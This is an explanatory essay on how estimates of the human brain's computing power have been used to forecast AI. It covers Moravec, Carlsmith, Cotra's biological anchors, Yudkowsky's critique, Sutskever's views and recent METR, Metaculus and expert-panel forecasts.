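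A journalist in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* says Hinton believes that models understand and reason just like people. Taken literally, this means that models use the same processes as people, which is too strong a claim, since Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add two numbers the way children learn to at school. Hinton doesn't need that claim to answer Searle, because a model, like Block's Martians, could understand a sentence or work through a problem in a way that no person does.

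## How the brain has been used to forecast AI

Step 5 is the claim that developers can obtain the compute and data that training needs. Forecasters have often used the brain to estimate how much compute training needs. If they know how many operations a brain performs each second, they can work out when a computer of the same power will be affordable, and perhaps what it would cost to train a machine to do what a person does.

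### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimate. He started with the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand what it does better than they understand most of the brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) treats the retina as a device for detecting edges and movement. About a million nerve fibres connect it to the rest of the brain, and each carries a signal about its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a computer can match the retina with 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

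Scaling by neuron count instead of size would lower the estimate to 10¹², because by Moravec's own counts the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina. An earlier estimate of his, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, did use neuron counts and came to 10¹³. Besides detecting edges, the retina can also anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives figures of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the retina alone, based on networks that predict its output in more detail. Carlsmith is very unsure of these figures and suspects that the networks use far more computation than the job requires.

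Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and it varies enormously between tasks. Moravec estimated that people doing general-purpose calculation manage less than one instruction a second, which is less than a hundred-trillionth of what he thought the brain could do.

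From the trend in prices, Moravec expected cheap computers that matched his estimate of the brain's power in the 2020s. The hardware arrived roughly on time. By 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but no program could make it do everything a person can. Moravec had allowed for some delay, and *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which robots with computers of this power would start to rival human intelligence. He also expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results. His estimate for the brain covers only the computing power needed to run such a program, while most later forecasts have concentrated on the computation needed to train it.

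### Carlsmith's four methods

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a much more thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), consulting more than 30 experts. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. The project grew out of arguments suggested by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do. He compares this to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks to buy for a new one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

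Carlsmith's main method counts the pulses sent between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a pulse reaches each one about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Many earlier estimates used rates of 10 or even 100 times a second, but the brain could not supply the energy for that. According to one study he cites, an average of only 1.8 pulses a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Multiplying the number of synapses by the pulse rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses through synapses per second. In the simplest model, each pulse adds one number to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per pulse in case the real process is more complicated, so his range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

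He thinks the same range covers computing whether each neuron fires and the changes involved in learning. Other signals, such as slow-acting chemicals, matter to what the brain does but probably add little computation. The total would rise to about 10²¹ if imitating each neuron took a network as large as the seven-layer one that Beniaguev and colleagues used for a rat neuron.

A second method, which Moravec used, measures the computation needed to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. An efficient image-recognition network uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex only recognised pictures, the estimate for the whole brain would be just 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per second. But it also helps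 with movement, prediction and learning, so Carlsmith treats estimates of this kind as weak evidence.

The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A computer can in principle do some operations without erasing anything, so this isn't quite a limit on computation. The fourth method compares how fast information travels around the brain and around a computer. One estimate of this kind gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but Carlsmith did not check it closely.

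Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second is required at less than 10%.

### A lifetime of computation

At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would perform roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which is long enough for a person to grow up and learn a profession. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

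| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in a billion seconds | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Training Grok 4 took more operations than a human brain performs in a lifetime, even at the top of Carlsmith's main range of estimates. So unless the brain does much more computation than he thinks, developers can already train a model with as many operations as a person uses to learn, which removes one possible objection to step 5.

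The comparison doesn't show that these models can do what a 32-year-old can. GPT-4 was trained with 20 lifetimes of computation by the central estimate, yet it could not have done most people's jobs. This may be because the brain performs more than 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, learns more from each operation, or starts with a large advantage from evolution. The arithmetic can't show which of these explanations is right, how much more compute today's training methods would need to make up the difference, or whether any amount would be enough.

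### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to deal with this uncertainty in a 2020 report. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several "biological anchors", each of which estimates the compute needed to train such a model by comparing training to something in nature. She then estimated when developers would be able to afford each amount of compute.

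| Anchor | What it assumes training takes | Rough FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much computation as a person's brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Network size, short horizon | a brain-sized network that learns from seconds of experience at a time | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Network size, medium horizon | the same network, with feedback after minutes to days | 10³³ | 30% |
| Network size, long horizon | the same network, with feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
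| Genome | a network with about as many weights as the genome has bytes, and feedback after very long periods | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | as much computation as all animals' nervous systems did while brains evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the network-size anchors. She assumed that a transformative model would use about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, somewhat more than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Trends in machine learning suggested that a network of that size would need very roughly 10¹⁴ examples. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁰ FLOP. Examples would be far longer for a model learning to run a company, which might have to act for months before anyone could tell whether it had done well. Lengthening each example from one second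 to 17 minutes multiplies the training compute by about 1,000.

For the evolution anchor, she estimated that all the animals alive at a typical moment, most of them tiny worms, together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or more than 300 million years, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

To turn these totals into dates, Cotra projected how quickly computation would get cheaper, how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much developers would be willing to spend. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022).

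In August 2022, Cotra moved her own 50% date earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability for AI arriving by 2036 to about 35%. She did so partly because she had come to think AI could transform the world by first automating AI research, which might require a narrower range of skills. By February 2026, Alexander no longer considered the original date plausible. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he credits the report with anticipating the AI boom and getting most of its disputed assumptions right, but says that most discussion is now about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

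Algorithms seem to have improved much faster than Cotra assumed. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4, and halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 180. At the slower rate, matching Grok 4's training with 2020 methods would take about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1/500 of Cotra's lowest network-size anchor. At the faster rate, it would take about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 1/11 of that anchor.

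### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary conversation in 1988, in which Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. (Moravec's book of that year expected the necessary power in a supercomputer by about 2010 and in a personal computer by about 2030.)

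Yudkowsky mainly argues that brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. As an illustration, he points out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks the brain's operations per second are a similarly poor basis for a forecast, because the compute a machine needs depends on its algorithms, and nobody knows which algorithms will be the first to work. A new method could reduce the requirement a thousandfold, as new methods have in the past.

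Yudkowsky considers it a good bet that people will eventually build human-level AI, because brains show that the problem has a solution. But he thinks this makes only the eventual outcome predictable, not the year. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Defenders of the report replied that it set a rough upper limit on the compute needed and did not try to identify the exact amount. They argued that if a brain-sized network trained with existing methods would be enough, AI should arrive by the time developers can afford one, and any better method would only make it arrive sooner. Yudkowsky answered that such a loose limit gives little information about when AI will arrive, and that Cotra had presented a probability for each year.

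Defenders of these forecasts also have a good reply to the objection that the brain's compute is no better a guide than its 20-watt power use. Machine learning performance has risen regularly with compute, as scaling laws describe, and has never depended in that way on a 20-watt power supply. So compute is at least the right kind of quantity to look at. But this evidence comes from artificial networks, and the brain is used only to guess how large a network has to be.

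Rapid growth in compute also makes that guess less important. At a growth rate of five times a year, roughly the recent pace for leading models, an error of a factor of ten changes the date by only 1.4 years. Compute would grow from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's main range in less than six years, and from Cotra's lowest anchor to her highest in about 24. But if compute only doubled every two years, growing from her lowest anchor to her highest would take more than a century.

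### Ranking animals and machines by compute

A model posted to an online forum in 2022 uses the brain more directly and assumes that capability is proportional to net training compute. For an animal, this is its brain's operations per second multiplied by the length of its life so far. The model's author ranked brains and artificial networks together.

| System | Training compute, in operations |
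|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| Part of a monkey's brain used for vision | 10²¹ |
| OpenAI's CLIP vision network | 10²¹ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, a network that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

The order looks sensible, and the author argued that such a simple rule could hardly fit so well by accident. He extended the trend in compute and expected AI to reach human level between 2026 and 2032, giving about a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032. He accepted that this might take new algorithms, but thought the main obstacle to finding them was the compute needed to test them.

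The ranking depends on comparisons that nobody knows how to make, such as weighing VPT's ability to craft diamond tools in Minecraft, which a cat could not learn, against a cat's ability to find its way around a real house. The author withdrew the claim that VPT played as well as trained people after an organiser of a Minecraft competition objected. The animals in the table also differ in much besides compute, including the size and structure of their brains, so the pattern can't show that compute is the cause.

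The model's biggest weakness appears in one of the author's own entries, the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They had performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, thousands of times the human figure, and had learned nothing. The model excludes such cases because it applies only to flexible networks with efficient learning algorithms. But step 4 depends on whether transformers are flexible and efficient enough, which is in question. The model assumes they are and then calculates a date from step 5.

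By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 later used more compute than the forecasting model's figure for a human, and Grok 4 used 50 times that figure. Neither could do everything a person can, so capability is not strictly proportional to compute. The forecast could still come true, since 2032 is some years away.

### Sutskever after the age of scaling

Ilya Sutskever has used the brain to argue both that AI will match people and that scaling alone won't get it there. He did so most fully in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever was then running the company Safe Superintelligence.

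He divided recent history into an age of research, from about 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because more data and compute reliably produced a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything. He therefore expected a return to research, "just with big computers". The Decoder (2025) covered the interview and later added his clarification that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

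He thinks the missing part is generalisation, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He thinks the models' resemblance to the first student would explain why they can do brilliantly on a test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

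A teenager, by contrast, can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. Sutskever attributes this to her good internal sense of how well she is doing. The equivalent in AI is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it will turn out. Without one, a model trained by reinforcement learning may have to finish a long attempt before it learns anything from it. Sutskever thinks a value function would make training more efficient, but he doesn't consider it the fundamental difference between models and people.

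When Patel asked how to make machines learn this well, Sutskever said he had ideas he couldn't discuss. He thought it was possible because people already learn this way. But he added that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If they do, and if the extra computation matters, such a machine could be harder to build.

Sutskever expected a system that can learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. He pointed out that a human being isn't an AGI in the usual sense, because nobody starts out knowing how to do every job. The system he expected would be more like an extremely able 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

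He has an interest in this conclusion, since his company has far less money than OpenAI and needs its ideas to matter more than scale. Still, the history he cites partly supports him. The 2012 image-recognition network used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64. But both designs became important because other people scaled them up.

The results of 2026 don't settle whether he was right. Models have improved very quickly at mathematics and unfamiliar games, but he had said progress would continue. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and better memory, which could count as either scaling or the new research he called for. Nobody is known to have trained a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times Grok 4's compute, so his specific claim remains untested.

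### The same brain, different expectations

Like Sutskever, Yann LeCun thinks that people and animals learn in a way that language models don't. He wants machines to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. In September 2026, he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

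Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often quote the essay, but in a September 2025 interview Sutton criticised language models for imitating what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He thinks animals are a better model for AI, and that anyone who understood how a squirrel's mind works would be most of the way to understanding a human mind.

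Andrej Karpathy distrusts the brain analogy because models come from imitating human text rather than from evolution. In October 2025 he said that developers are building something more like ghosts than animals, and he put AGI about a decade away. He expected existing methods to remain useful but listed several things that still had to be added, including the ability to keep learning after training.

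People who expect scaling to be enough can accept that models learn less efficiently than humans. They argue that a developer can make up for this with more data, practice and compute, then copy the trained model as often as she likes. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn accounting, the training may still be cheap per copy when a million copies can use what it learned. The two sides therefore disagree about whether inefficient learning only makes training more expensive or also prevents models from handling tasks for which nobody can supply enough practice.

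Anthropic is among the more optimistic forecasters. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that in 2027, if the current trend holds, AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks.

### What current forecasts are based on

That forecast extends a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and doesn't depend on the brain. METR records how long various tasks take skilled people, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In spring 2026 the result for one of Anthropic's models was at least 16 hours, and by recent estimates this length doubles about every four months. A month of work is about 160 hours, or about 3.3 doublings from 16, so the trend would reach it about 13 months later, in spring 2027. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A model that completes half of month-long tasks may also be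 far from replacing a person who completes nearly all of them.

Other forecasts pool many people's judgement. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a conversation test, a reading test and a mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The tasks for the "first general AI system" are much harder, and include assembling a complicated model car from its instructions.

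The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about a still more demanding standard, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050. The institute also says recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

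| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 50% by 2040 | brain, plus trends in computing |
| Forum model, 2022 | AGI | 75% by 2032 | brain, plus trends in computing |
| Sutskever, 2025 | AI learns as well as a person | about 2030 to 2045 | judgement |
| Karpathy, 2025 | AGI | about 2035 | judgement |
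| Anthropic, 2026 | AI does tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | measured trend |
| Metaculus, 2026 | one system passes a fixed list of harder tests | October 2032 | pooled judgement |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 | pooled judgement |

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from differing definitions. Anthropic's forecast for 2027 and the experts' date of 2050 could both be right, because a system might complete week-long programming tasks decades before it outperformed most lawyers, managers and therapists.

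AI forecasts rely less on the brain now than they did in 2020. Cotra needed it because no AI system was close enough to human performance for her to forecast from a trend in model capabilities. Forecasters can now compare models with people on the same tasks, without guessing how many computer operations are equivalent to a synapse's activity. But they can't tell from a performance trend whether improvement will stop before human level. Sutskever still relies on the brain to answer that doubt. He expects current methods to stall, and is confident of further progress only because people show that better learning is possible.
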